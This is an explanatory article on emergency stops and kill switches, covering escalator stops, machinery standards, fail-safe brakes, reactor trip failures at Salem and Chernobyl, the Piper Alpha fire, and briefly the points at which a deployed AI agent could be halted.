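# Emergency kill switches and the problem of shutting down high-stakes automated systems

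## What an emergency stop is and what it must do

An emergency stop, or kill switch, is a way to quickly halt a machine, an industrial plant, a market or a software system when it endangers people or property. It is separate from the normal shutdown procedure. Escalators, trains, nuclear reactors, oil platforms and stock exchanges all have emergency stops. The European Union's AI Act now requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Emergency stops in older technologies have a long record of both successes and failures, and many of the failures had little to do with the hardware.

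The red button beside an escalator is one of the simplest emergency stops. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey, aged 40, fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station in Somerville, a suburb of Boston. His clothing caught in the machinery and tightened around his throat. About twelve people walked past before one of them called 911, roughly 18 minutes after the fall, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026). Perez (2026) writes in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technology, that two riders pulled at McCluskey briefly and moved on. Nobody pressed the marked button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

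The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, then launched a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. In July the same escalator trapped a second rider, a woman whose clothing also caught. WHDH (2026) reported that this time the person ahead of her pressed the stop button, which by Perez's account happened within about two minutes. The woman injured her hand.

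The campaign may deserve the credit, but two incidents are too few to tell. McCluskey's death had been in the news for months, and in July a fellow rider happened to be right in front of the woman when she fell. Either explanation also fits a case from June, when passers-by pressed the stop for someone whose loose clothing had caught in an escalator and rescuers freed that person unhurt, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026).

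Every emergency stop depends on four steps. A person or an instrument has to notice the danger, decide that it warrants a stop, and act. The system then has to reach a safe state, where it does no further harm and people can leave it as it is. The riders who pulled at McCluskey had noticed the danger and decided to help, but they did not stop the escalator. The 911 caller also acted, but the call could only summon help, and about four more minutes passed before staff reached McCluskey. It is harder to say why the others walked on. Some may have thought he was asleep, and some may have seen the button and assumed it was for staff.

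An emergency stop can fail even when people use it correctly. In Vancouver, a gearbox failure on a descending escalator at Granville station disabled all of its safety and braking systems at once. Technical Safety BC's *Granville Station Escalator Runaway Incident* (2023) records that the weight of the passengers then drove the steps too fast several times, including after someone had pressed the emergency stop. Riders fell and piled up at the bottom. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards that were supposed to back each other up.

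### How an emergency stop differs from a normal shutdown

A normal shutdown is gradual, because it is meant to leave the machine, and whatever is in or on it, in good order. Perez gives the example of Washington Metro escalators in the 1980s, which had a "glide stop" for ordinary halts that brought the steps gently to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres). An emergency stop takes effect at once and can throw people off their feet, a risk the designer accepts because the alternative is presumably worse.

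The international standard ISO 13850 sets out what an emergency stop on machinery must do. By definition, a single human action must be enough to trigger it (ISO, 2006). The device may be a palm button, rope, bar, handle or foot pedal, according to a summary by ANSI, the American standards body, but a pedal may not have a cover that would get in the way. The stop must work at all times. It must also override all other functions in every operating mode, without disabling equipment for releasing trapped people (ISO, 1996). The override rule applies even when a machine is halfway through a command, a second person presses "start", or the controller itself is faulty.

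The 1996 edition also contains a timeline of an emergency stop. It begins when a person becomes aware that a stop is necessary, a step that engineers cannot build into a button. Activation and reset follow, and the machinery can then be restarted as a separate step.

The standard does not apply to machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, according to the catalogue entry for ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015). It also treats the stop as a "complementary" measure. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* explains that this means the stop does not keep anyone away from the hazard. Guards and fences do that, and the stop is there in case they fail.

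Passenger alarms on trains deliberately break the override rule. If a passenger pulls the alarm on a current British train standing at a platform, the brakes apply. Between stations, the alarm only alerts the driver. The train keeps going, and the driver chooses whether to stop there or carry on to the next platform, where people can get off safely. This is sensible but has a drawback, which Perez illustrates with a 2013 incident at Holland Park on the London Underground. An electrical fault in a motor filled a carriage with smoke, and passengers pulled the alarm. It worked as its designers intended, but nobody had told the passengers this. They saw no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including some children, climbed out onto the track.

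How a machine comes to rest is a separate question from what makes it stop. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories:

- **Category 0:** the power to the moving parts goes off immediately, and the machine coasts or drops to a halt without control.
- **Category 1:** the machine brakes under power, in a controlled way, and the power goes off once it has stopped.
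- **Category 2:** the machine stops under control and the power stays on.

The American standard NFPA 79 uses the same three categories, according to Control Design. Category 0 is probably the safest for a small conveyor, but a heavy spinning drum may coast for a long time once its motor loses power. Category 1 suits the drum better because the motor can brake it in seconds before the power is cut. Category 2 is for pauses, such as when a robot arm holds its position while a worker changes its operating mode. It may not be used to stop a machine in the event of danger, according to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the industrial sensor maker wenglor. While the power is on, a fault or a stray command can set the machine moving again.

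A chemical plant needs a more complex shutdown than category 1 describes. Its vessels and pipes are full of hot, pressurised chemicals, some still reacting, and a sudden stop can set off a runaway reaction or a toxic gas leak, as Perez explains. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed sequence of steps. Some systems cause harm if they stop at all, or if they stop in the wrong place.

### Fail-safe design

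An emergency stop button works only if its signal reaches the brake. Wires break, hoses burst and batteries run flat, often in the same accident that makes the stop necessary. A fail-safe system therefore needs power, a signal or an attentive operator to keep running, and the loss of any of these brings it to its safe state.

The railway air brake is the classic example. In the earliest version, the locomotive pumped compressed air down a pipe to apply the brakes, so a burst hose left the train without brakes. George Westinghouse's automatic brake, from the 1870s, reversed this. The pipe stays full of compressed air while the train runs, and each car carries its own small tank of air. When the pressure in the pipe falls, a valve on each car lets air from the tank into the brake cylinder, which applies the brakes. The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe. A burst hose also lets air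 out, as does a coupling that snaps and splits the train, so both halves brake automatically. In 1889, Perez recounts, the British Board of Trade gained the power to order "self-applying" brakes on passenger trains.

Besides the air brake, which guards against broken equipment, a train can have a dead man's switch in case the driver collapses. The driver has to keep a handle or pedal pressed, and letting go cuts the power and applies the brakes. Because a slumped body can hold a pedal down, many railways added a device that requires the driver to respond at intervals and stops the train if no response comes. Software engineers use the same idea in a keep-alive signal, a permission that somebody must renew regularly to keep the system from halting.

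Rules, like machines, can be fail-safe. Victorian train crews warned following trains by clipping small explosive charges, called detonators, to the rail. A driver who ran over one had to stop and then go forward cautiously. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which Perez consulted, a driver who then received no further signal had to treat the silence as a danger signal and stop.

Process plants commonly follow the same principle, using safety valves that need power to stay in the running position and move to the safe position when power is lost. Perez notes that this is the dominant industry practice, though the relevant standard does not require it. It has helped in at least one situation that the designers can hardly have foreseen. In 2017, investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. They discovered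 it only because the controllers had entered a "failed safe state" and shut the process down.

None of this helps where there is no safe state to fall back on. A train can stand still on level track, but an aircraft at cruising height has to keep flying, so cutting its engines would not make it safe. Stored energy also runs out. Crews set hand brakes on a parked train as well, because air leaks from its brake system.

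### Manual and automatic stops

A person activates a manual stop, while an automatic stop activates when an instrument reads a value past a set limit. Engineers call either kind of activation a trip, and the condition that sets it off is the trigger. In a refinery, the automatic layer consists of sensors, a controller and shutdown valves. It can react faster than any operator, and it can respond at night to a reading that a tired person would explain away.

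An accident at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014 illustrates that last point. High-pressure alarms began to sound at 2:51 in the morning. The operators blamed the pressure on a familiar problem with condensed water in the pipes, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's report, which Perez quotes. The pressure actually came from methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and the release killed four workers.

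Automatic stops respond only to what somebody thought to measure. Before the explosion at a Glasgow factory in 2004, gas had leaked from a corroded buried pipe into a basement that had no gas detector, so no alarm sounded. A passer-by can smell something odd without a sensor, which is a good reason to keep a manual stop even on a highly automated system, provided that the person who notices also has stop authority, the recognised right to order a halt. Everybody has it on an escalator, but in a Californian refinery any employee may recommend a shutdown and only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

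Stops can fail in two ways. A missed trip lets a danger continue, and a spurious trip stops the system when there is no danger. The harm from a missed trip is more obvious, but spurious trips do harm too. A needless emergency stop on an escalator can injure the people riding it. On the railway, it delays other trains. The English operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which Perez reports caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or nearly 19 minutes each. Repeated false trips also erode trust. Staff who see a sensor trip falsely every week are tempted to install a bypass, which deliberately disables the sensor or the stop, so the system won't stop for the next real danger.

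Making one error rarer usually makes the other more common. A lower pressure limit trips the system in more real emergencies, but also during more harmless fluctuations. Better sensors reduce this conflict, and so does fitting three sensors and tripping when any two agree, but neither removes it. The Washington Metro faced the same choice with its escalators. For years it avoided drawing attention to the stop buttons because officials feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs in 1989, after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

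### What there is to stop in an AI system

Unlike an escalator, which has one motor and one button, an AI system has several parts that somebody could halt, often controlled by different companies. The first is the model's weights, the stored numbers that training produced. Anyone who holds a copy can run the model, so deleting one copy does not affect the others. The weights do nothing until servers load them and compute with them, and switching off those servers halts that running copy. As Perez points out, a model asked to send an email only produces a request, and a separate program with access to the email account sends the message. An AI model connected to tools and accounts in this way, so that its output leads to action, is called an agent. The separate program is conventional software, and its owner can stop it whatever the model produces. A bank, email provider or cloud company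 can also close the agent's accounts or revoke its credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open them, without touching the model. Halting the system at one of these points may leave the activity running at another. Switching off the agent's servers, for example, does not cancel tasks it has already scheduled on someone else's machine or reverse payments it has already made.

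## Reactor trips: Salem and Chernobyl

Unlike an AI system, a nuclear reactor has a single process that an emergency stop must halt, the chain reaction in its fuel. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases heat and more neutrons, and these split further nuclei. Control rods absorb neutrons, so operators raise them to increase power and lower them to reduce it. A trip, also called a scram, sends the rods into the core as fast as the design allows. Radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel after a trip, so the reactor reaches a safe state only if the cooling also works.

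Reactor trips failed in two different ways in the 1980s. At Salem, in New Jersey, the automatic trip failed to work on two occasions, and operators shut the reactor down by hand. At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, the control rods began to move as soon as an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and their movement probably helped destroy the reactor.

### From sensor to falling rod

Salem 1 is a pressurised water reactor made by Westinghouse. Its sensors measure conditions such as the water level in the steam generators, the vessels in which the reactor's heat boils water for the turbine. Electronic circuits compare each reading with a fixed limit. If enough readings cross their limits, logic circuits cut the voltage to a coil in each of two trip breakers, which are large switches on the power supply that holds up the control rods. The loss of voltage releases a latch, the latch frees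 a lever, and the lever lifts a bar that opens the breaker. The rods then drop into the core.

The two breakers sit in series on the same supply, so either can trip the reactor alone, according to *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an analysis by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The coil is fail-safe, since a cut wire or a dead power supply also trips the reactor.

The counting step in the logic is called voting. Suppose that a single sensor has a 1% chance of causing a missed trip and a 1% chance of causing a spurious one, and that sensors err independently of one another. Different voting rules then give the following results:

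| Arrangement | Missed trip | Spurious trip |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, either one trips | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

A second sensor makes one error much rarer but nearly doubles the other. With three sensors and a two-out-of-three vote, both errors become about 33 times rarer. To miss a real danger, two of the three sensors have to fail together. Each of the three possible pairs has a 1% times 1% chance of doing so, for a total of about 0.03%. The same calculation applies to false alarms. Technicians can also take one sensor out for testing and leave two in service.

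Voting works only if the sensors are independent. If a technician sets all three to the same wrong limit, they will all make the same error and the vote will not catch it. Voting also protects only the parts of the system before the vote, and at Salem the fault was after it.

### Salem 1, February 1983

On 25 February 1983, the Salem 1 reactor was starting up at 12% power when the water level in a steam generator fell below the trip limit. This happened at 12:21 a.m., according to the timeline in What is Nuclear's *The 1983 Salem ATWS Event*. The sensors and the logic worked, but neither breaker opened. The operators tripped the reactor by hand 25 seconds later, and the control rods fell.

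The operators took about half an hour to realise that the automatic trip had failed. Dircks (1983), then the NRC's executive director for operations, reported in *Salem Restart Status Report* that the control room showed that the system had called for a trip, but the operators "neither understood nor trusted the indications". In interviews they could not say whether a red light on one panel meant that the system had called for a trip or that the breakers had opened. They ordered a trip after checking the state of the plant themselves and concluding that it needed one.

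Their distrust had some basis. When the plant's owner, Public Service Electric and Gas, ran tests in March, it found that a signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could set off the trip alarm without being long enough to trip the reactor, so an alarm without a trip could be harmless. The written procedure also required a manual trip only if the power stayed high or the rods failed to go in, not on the alarm alone. The NRC had the owner rewrite it so that operators would trip the reactor at once on a clear sign that the system had signaled for a trip. NRC staff accepted that this might cause a few needless manual trips.

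An NRC team arrived the next day, and its questions led the owner's staff to re-examine a computer printout from 22 February. They found that both breakers had failed then as well. The reactor had been at 20% power when an electrical fault knocked out equipment and instruments and set off many alarms. The operators decided to trip the reactor. One of them accidentally pulled the J-shaped handle off the switch and had to push it back on before he could turn it. The automatic trip signal came at almost the same moment, but the breakers did not respond. The manual trip followed about three seconds later, so the shutdown looked like an ordinary manual trip. The staff who reviewed it asked why the operators had stopped the reactor but did not check whether the breakers had responded to the automatic signal.

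The manual switch worked because it not only cut the voltage to the first coil, as the automatic signal had done, but also sent current to a second one, the shunt trip coil, which opens the breaker by a separate mechanism. The first coil was fail-safe and had lost its voltage as designed, but the mechanical latch it was meant to release had stuck. The shunt coil needs power to work, so it is not fail-safe. NRC rules did not require it to meet safety standards, and the plant's safety analysis did not assume it would work.

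Dircks lists several likely reasons for the sticking, including dirt, wear, poor lubrication and more frequent use than the designers had intended, with wear the most probable. Nobody had done preventive maintenance on the breakers since they were installed. Breakers had also failed earlier at Salem 2, the neighbouring reactor, one in a test in August 1982 and one during a real trip on 6 January 1983, when the other breaker opened and shut the reactor down. Workers then cleaned and lubricated the mechanisms at Salem 1 while a Westinghouse representative watched, but they did not follow Westinghouse's latest recommendations. The work orders classed the job as unrelated to safety, so nobody checked its quality. NRC investigators suspected that the wrong lubrication in January had added corrosion to the other problems.

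The owner tested each breaker through the fail-safe coil every two months and exercised the breakers weekly through the shunt coil. Both breakers opened properly on 20 February, two days before they first failed together. Such tests show only whether a breaker opened, not how close it came to sticking. Westinghouse would not ship a breaker that needed more than 31 ounces of force (about 880 grams) to lift its trip bar, and an NRC consultant found one at Salem that needed 38. Westinghouse had never specified how much force the latch mechanism had to deliver. The weekly exercises probably made the problem worse, because every operation wore or shook the parts. The NRC had the owner cut the exercises to once a month and add measurements of force and opening time.

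A monthly timing test later caught a slow breaker at Salem 1. In July 1991, the breaker took 0.267 seconds to open through its fail-safe coil, against a limit of 0.167 seconds, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 93-09*. Tests of the shunt coils had gone well that day, so testing those coils alone would have missed the fault.

Nobody was hurt in 1983, and the reactor was undamaged. NRC analysts later estimated the probability of core damage at about 0.23% for each of the two events, assuming operators had a one-in-ten chance of failing to trip the reactor by hand. The analysts acknowledged that their model did not account for the reactor's low power on 25 February, so the figure may be too high for that event.

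### What a second breaker is worth

Two breakers should be far more reliable than one, but a shared weakness removes some of that advantage. Engineers measure the reliability of an emergency stop by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when called on.

Suppose that a single channel breaks on average 0.02 times a year, or once in fifty years, and that nobody can tell that it is broken until the yearly test. Write λ for the failure rate and T for the time between tests. Immediately after a test the channel works. The chance that it has broken then grows steadily and reaches λT, or 2%, just before the next test. The average over the year is half of that:

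PFD (one channel) = λT / 2 = 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 1%

Now add a second, independent channel, so that either one can trip the reactor. At a time t after the test, the chance that both are broken is (λt)². Averaged over the year, this gives:

PFD (two independent channels) = (λT)² / 3 = 0.0004 / 3 ≈ 0.013%

The result is a little higher than 1% of 1%, because both channels are most likely to be broken at the same time of year, shortly before the test. It is still 75 times lower than the figure for a single channel.

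Finally, suppose that a tenth of all failures are common-cause failures and disable both channels. Engineers write β for this share. The other nine tenths still strike the channels separately:

PFD (with common cause) = ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2 ≈ 0.011% + 0.1% ≈ 0.11%

The pair now fails about once in 900 demands instead of once in 7,500, and common-cause failures account for nine tenths of the total. A third identical channel would hardly help, because it would almost eliminate coinciding independent failures but leave common-cause failures at 0.1% of demands. If different equipment in the second channel cut the common-cause share of each channel's failures from a tenth to a hundredth, two channels would fail on only about 0.023% of demands.

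More frequent testing also helps, because it shortens the time a fault can stay hidden. After the Salem failures, the owner proposed testing each breaker's fail-safe coil every 31 days, according to Houston's NRC memorandum, *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1*. In the example above, testing monthly instead of yearly reduces the 0.11% to less than 0.01%.

The failure rates here are illustrative and do not describe Salem's breakers. The formulas hold only if the failure rate is constant and low enough that λT is well below 1. Each test must also find every fault, do no damage, and lead to an immediate repair that leaves the channel as good as new. When the system is needed must be unrelated to the state of the equipment, and β must be known, though engineers estimate it from rather few cases.

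Most of these conditions did not hold at Salem. The parts were wearing out, so their failure rate was rising, and the tests did not reveal the fault and added to the wear. The two breakers were the same model and had missed the same maintenance, which made them much more likely to fail together than if their failures had been independent. A real trip can also serve as a test if somebody checks afterwards which parts worked. If anyone had done this on 22 February, the second failure three days later would probably not have happened.

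### The American rule on diverse equipment

NRC staff reported on the Salem events in NUREG-0977 and on their implications for other plants in NUREG-1000. The NRC's *Issue 75*, which summarises the outcome, attributes the failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance. In July 1983 the NRC ordered changes at American reactors. Plants with Westinghouse or Babcock & Wilcox reactors had to connect the shunt coil to the automatic signal. All plants had to test each trip mechanism separately, test equipment after maintenance, and analyse every unplanned shutdown before restarting.

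The events also hastened a decision on the broader question of whether a reactor needs a second, different way of shutting down, which regulators had been studying since at least 1973. In the industry, an "anticipated transient" is a disturbance that a plant should expect now and then, such as a loss of feedwater. *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram* (Minogue, 1983), a paper from the NRC's research office, reports that these occurred about ten times a year on average. If the rods fail to go in during one, the core may melt.

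In 1981 the NRC had published three possible rules for comment. Most replies came from electricity companies, and the most frequent comment was that no rule was needed. Minogue's paper gives the case against a rule, which was that existing trip systems already had redundancy and some diversity, that they met approved standards, and that the NRC could deal with unreliable plants individually. The case for a rule was that redundancy protects against random, independent faults but not against common-cause failures like the one that had just happened at Salem. The staff recommended a rule, at an estimated cost of $3.5 million to $5.5 million per plant and about $525 million in total.

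The draft called for a diverse scram system, with its own means of cutting power to the rods, at plants made by Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox. The staff separately proposed extending this requirement to Westinghouse plants such as Salem. The final 1984 regulation, 10 CFR 50.62, left out that extension. Westinghouse plants instead had to install separate equipment that would stop the turbine and start the emergency feedwater to limit the damage if the rods failed to drop.

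Different mechanisms seldom wear out in the same way at the same time. The shunt coils at Salem had also gone without preventive maintenance, yet they worked on both days. Diverse equipment would not have cured the plant's poor maintenance, however, and a badly run plant can neglect two different systems as easily as two identical ones. At a June 1983 meeting recorded in the NRC's *Electrical Systems Minutes* (1983), J. Ebersole suggested that the staff look for common-cause failures in all of a reactor's safety systems, not only the trip system.

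According to the copy on CustomsMobile, the regulation requires boiling water reactors to have equipment that automatically stops the coolant recirculation pumps if a scram fails. With less flow, more of the water in the core turns to steam, which slows the chain reaction in these reactors, although it sped up the reaction at Chernobyl.

### Chernobyl: what pressing AZ-5 did

The calculation above assumes that an emergency stop makes the reactor safer if it operates. That was not true of Chernobyl's fourth reactor on 26 April 1986. The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which water carries away heat and graphite blocks slow neutrons so that they can split more uranium. The water also absorbs some neutrons. Steam absorbs fewer, while the graphite keeps slowing them, so boiling can raise the reactor's power, which then produces more steam.

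The Chernobyl staff were testing whether a slowing turbine could still supply electricity to the cooling pumps. Their plan required at least 700 megawatts of heat, but the power fell to about 30 megawatts, and they could raise it only to 200, around 6% of full power. Xenon, a by-product of the chain reaction that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core. To compensate, the operators withdrew nearly all of the control rods. Staff at another plant calculated after the accident that the neutron absorption left in the core was equivalent to about eight rods, against a required minimum of 15. The operators probably did not know this figure. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation.

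The design of the rods made this dangerous, as *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group, explains. A graphite section called a displacer hung below the absorbing part of most rods. When a rod was fully up, its displacer sat in the middle of the 7-metre-high core, with 1.25 metres of water at each end. The displacer kept water out of the space that the absorber had left. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the rod had a greater effect when it moved back in.

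When an operator pressed the emergency button, AZ-5, the rods started down from the top. The absorbers began to weaken the reaction in the upper part of the core, but at the bottom the graphite pushed the last 1.25 metres of water out of each channel, which strengthened the reaction there. The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second, so pushing out the water took about three seconds, and a rod needed 18 seconds to go in completely. They were slow because they fitted tightly in channels full of water, which damped their movement.

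With enough rods already partly inserted, the reduction at the top would have outweighed the increase at the bottom. A Soviet commission's report, reprinted by the IAEA, includes calculations of this effect made after the accident. If the absorption left in the core was equivalent to about 30 rods, pressing the button strongly reduced reactivity, the measure of whether the chain reaction is growing or dying away. At 15 rods, the reduction in the first six seconds was small, and at seven rods, the button increased reactivity for the first eight seconds.

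Two other conditions made it worse. Xenon had built up in the middle of the core, so the upper and lower halves were behaving almost like separate reactors, and weakening the reaction in the top half had little effect on the bottom half. The cooling water was entering the core only about 3°C below its boiling point, so a small rise in power near the bottom could turn much of it to steam, and the steam would raise the power further.

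The commission pieced together the last minute from the plant's records:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:23:04 | The test begins, and four of the eight cooling pumps start to slow down |
| 01:23:40 | An operator presses AZ-5, and the rods start to move down |
| 01:23:43 | Instruments signal that the power is rising too fast and has passed 530 megawatts |
| 01:23:47 | The coolant flow drops sharply, and the steam pressure jumps |
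| 01:23:49 | A signal warns of high pressure around the core, a sign of a burst fuel channel |
| 01:24 | The operators' log records severe shocks and rods that have stopped short of the bottom |

In one set of calculations, total power reached 31 or 64 times its starting level after 6.5 seconds, depending on small differences in how the power was distributed at the start. Fuel in the lower core overheated, broke up and burst its channels. The space around the core could withstand the steam from only two burst channels. When more burst, the pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne cover above the core and jammed the rods about halfway down. The rest of the cooling water flashed to steam, and power rose uncontrollably throughout the core.

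The reactor had 211 control rods, and its designers had argued that having so many made up for their slow movement. But almost all the rods that the button inserted, including those designated as emergency rods, had the same kind of displacer and moved at the same speed. A hundred more rods of the same design, also withdrawn to the top, would have added to the surge at the bottom of the core.

### The warning from Ignalina and the revised account

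Engineers had discovered the problem more than two years earlier. In late 1983, tests during the start-up of the first reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, showed that inserting the rods from the top could briefly increase reactivity. Engineers found the same effect when they tested Chernobyl's fourth reactor during its start-up. The institute responsible for the design's science warned that an emergency trip could increase reactivity after a fall in power, and that closer study would probably reveal other dangerous situations.

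The chief design engineer informed the other RBMK plants and promised changes to the rods. He also recommended that operators fully withdraw no more than 150 of them and keep the others at least half a metre inside the core. He never made the changes, and the plants never adopted the limit. The IAEA's advisers attributed this to a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never arise. The limit might not have been enough anyway, since the commission found that it would still have let an operator leave absorption equivalent to only three to five rods in the core.

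At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the accident on an extremely improbable series of rule violations by the staff and did not mention the flaw in the rods. The advisory group largely accepted this account in its first report, INSAG-1, which the IAEA passed on to member states in *Post-Accident Review Meeting* (1986). Western analysts then had trouble reproducing the power surge from the published data and began to look for another cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the rod effect in 1987.

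INSAG-7 withdrew several of the accusations. INSAG-1 had said in 1986 that running the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts was banned, but no such ban existed. The chief engineer had authorised disconnecting the emergency cooling system, and this had no effect on the accident. The operators had also disabled an automatic trip meant to shut the reactor down when the turbine stopped. INSAG-1 had stated that this trip "would have saved the reactor". INSAG-7 notes that the plant's procedures required disabling the trip at low power, and that the trip might well have destroyed the reactor 36 seconds earlier, because it would have inserted the same rods.

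The group still held the operators partly responsible, because they had changed the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power and had run the reactor with too many rods withdrawn. Even well-designed rods would have acted too slowly from that position. But the operators thought the 15-rod minimum was for keeping the power evenly spread, and nobody had told them that the emergency stop depended on it.

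It is still not certain that the rods started the surge. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes a rival view in which the slowing pumps and slightly warmer water set off boiling at the bottom of the core. The institute that had designed the reactor also calculated that the rods alone could not have damaged the fuel, although it had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The commission rejected the calculation because small changes in the starting data greatly altered the results. It also found nothing in the records before 01:23:40 that called for a shutdown, and could not establish why the operator pressed the button. Another Soviet institute had compared 13 possible causes with the recorded data, and only the rod displacers fitted. The evidence therefore favours the rods as the trigger, with steam causing most of the damage afterwards. The advisory group thought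 it enough that the flaw existed and could have caused the accident.

Soviet engineers announced their main remedies within six weeks of the explosion. They kept the rods partly inserted and later replaced them with a design that left no column of water at the bottom. They cut the time needed to insert the rods from 18 seconds to 12 and added a separate set of 24 fast rods that could act within 2.5 seconds. Operators now needed two keys to bypass the emergency system. Engineers had proposed several of these changes before the accident, including the redesigned rods and the separate fast system.

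## Offshore platforms: Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon

At Salem and Chernobyl, one control room ran the whole reactor, so the people who saw the danger could also shut the reactor down. Offshore, control is sometimes split between platforms or officers. Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, was connected by pipeline to other platforms that had their own managers. When Piper Alpha caught fire on 6 July 1988, two of those platforms kept pumping oil into the shared pipeline, and 167 people died. On the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico where 11 people died on 20 April 2010, two officers shared command, and it was unclear which of them could order the rig to disconnect from its well.

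### Piper Alpha and its pipelines

Piper Alpha stood about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. Its operator, Occidental Petroleum, had built it for oil and later added gas equipment next to the control room. At about 21:45 on the night of the fire, a pump handling condensate, a liquid that separates from natural gas, stopped. Workers apparently tried to start a second pump, not knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve and left a loose metal cover over the opening. Condensate leaked out and exploded at about 22:00. Macleod and Richardson write in *Piper Alpha* that as little as 30 kg may have escaped. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, thought this sequence was the most likely cause of the explosion but could not prove it, because most of the wreckage lay on the seabed.

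The explosion started an oil fire, wrecked the control room and cut off communications. Before escaping, the control room operator pressed the emergency stop, which should have closed the wells and the valve on the oil export line. Nobody pressed the separate buttons for the gas pipelines, though most of the valves on those lines probably closed when the power failed. The oil export valve appears to have leaked. Sylvester-Evans (1990) also suspected in *Background* that a valve on one gas line had stayed open, because the platform's flare kept burning steadily.

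Even a tight valve could not have isolated the platform fully. Lloyd's Market Association (2025) writes that the gas risers, the pipes rising from the seabed to the platform, had no shut-off valves. Sylvester-Evans lists an emergency valve for every pipeline, but these were on the platform itself. Closing one kept gas out of the platform's equipment, while the riser below it stayed full and open to miles of pipeline. The fire heated the risers until they burst:

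| Pipeline | Contents (tonnes) | Riser burst at about |
|---|---|---|
| Gas from the Tartan platform | 450 | 22:20 |
| Gas to MCP-01, a compression platform | 1,280 | 22:50 |
| Gas to and from the Claymore platform | 260 | 23:20 |
| Oil to the Flotta terminal in Orkney | 70,000 | 23:00 to 23:30 |

Gas first escaped from the Tartan line at about 3 tonnes a second. At that rate the line would have emptied in two and a half minutes, but the flow slowed as the pressure fell, and the gas fed a large fire under the platform for much longer.

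### Why Claymore and Tartan kept producing

Oil from Tartan flowed to Claymore, and the combined stream joined Piper Alpha's oil at a Y-shaped junction on the way to Flotta. Tartan and Claymore maintained the pressure in the shared line as long as they kept pumping. Because Piper Alpha's valve leaked, some of their oil could flow backwards and out of the broken pipe. The oil flooded one deck, spilled onto the deck below and burned there against the gas lines.

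According to Macleod and Richardson, Tartan began shutting down its oil production at about 22:40 and Claymore at about 23:00. Lloyd's Market Association puts Claymore's shutdown slightly earlier, 55 minutes after the first explosion. The Tartan gas line had burst about 20 minutes before Tartan began shutting down its oil production.

Piper Alpha's radio operator sent mayday calls from 22:04 until smoke and fire forced him out four minutes later. By about 22:20, the managers of Claymore and Tartan both knew that there had been an explosion and that Piper Alpha was on fire, but not how severe the fire was. They assumed that somebody would tell them to shut down if necessary, according to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a summary of Cullen's report. Both waited for word from Aberdeen. Steve Rae, an electrician who survived the fire, said at a workshop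 recorded in the National Academies' *The Piper Alpha and the Deepwater Horizon* (2018) that Claymore's manager wanted permission from Occidental's emergency control centre onshore before stopping production. Tartan had a different operator, Texaco.

Each manager could have shut down his own platform, but nobody had trained them for an emergency on someone else's. The arrangement relied on a message from the platform in trouble, and the explosion had destroyed the means of sending one. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book had dealt with a similar problem by treating silence as a danger signal. If a rule had required neighbouring platforms to shut down when they lost contact with a burning one, nobody would have needed to give an order. The rule would have caused some unnecessary shutdowns, though probably few if it required both a fire and a loss of contact.

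The cost of stopping may also have mattered, but the evidence is indirect. At its peak in 1979, Piper Alpha produced oil worth $5 million a day. According to Rae, Occidental normally closed the platform for three to six weeks in summer to test its safety valves, but kept producing in 1988 because demand and cash flow were too high to stop. This suggests how the company weighed lost production when planning maintenance, but does not show that the Claymore manager was thinking about money that night.

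### Fire pumps on manual

Piper Alpha's fire pumps were meant to start automatically. They drew in seawater through openings below the platform, and a pump that started without warning could injure a diver within 5 metres of an opening, despite the protective grilles. A few years earlier, a pump had sucked a diver into a pipe, though he survived. Staff therefore switched the pumps to manual whenever divers were in the water. Diving was so common that the pumps were on manual most of the time.

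This was a bypass, although it was meant to protect people. Other platforms used it only when divers were working close to the intakes. A 1983 audit recommended that Piper Alpha end its broader practice, but it continued. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that Cullen found the broader practice was unique to Piper Alpha.

After the explosion on Piper Alpha, someone had to reach the fire pumps to start them. Two men put on breathing apparatus and set out through the smoke, but were never seen again. The platform's own firefighting system put no water on the fire.

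The sprinkler system might not have worked well even on automatic. In tests two months earlier, about half the sprinkler heads in the module with the worst fires had been blocked, and the explosion may have broken the water main. Water would not have put out the burning oil, but Macleod and Richardson think it might have cooled the gas lines enough to keep the first one from bursting, or at least to delay that significantly.

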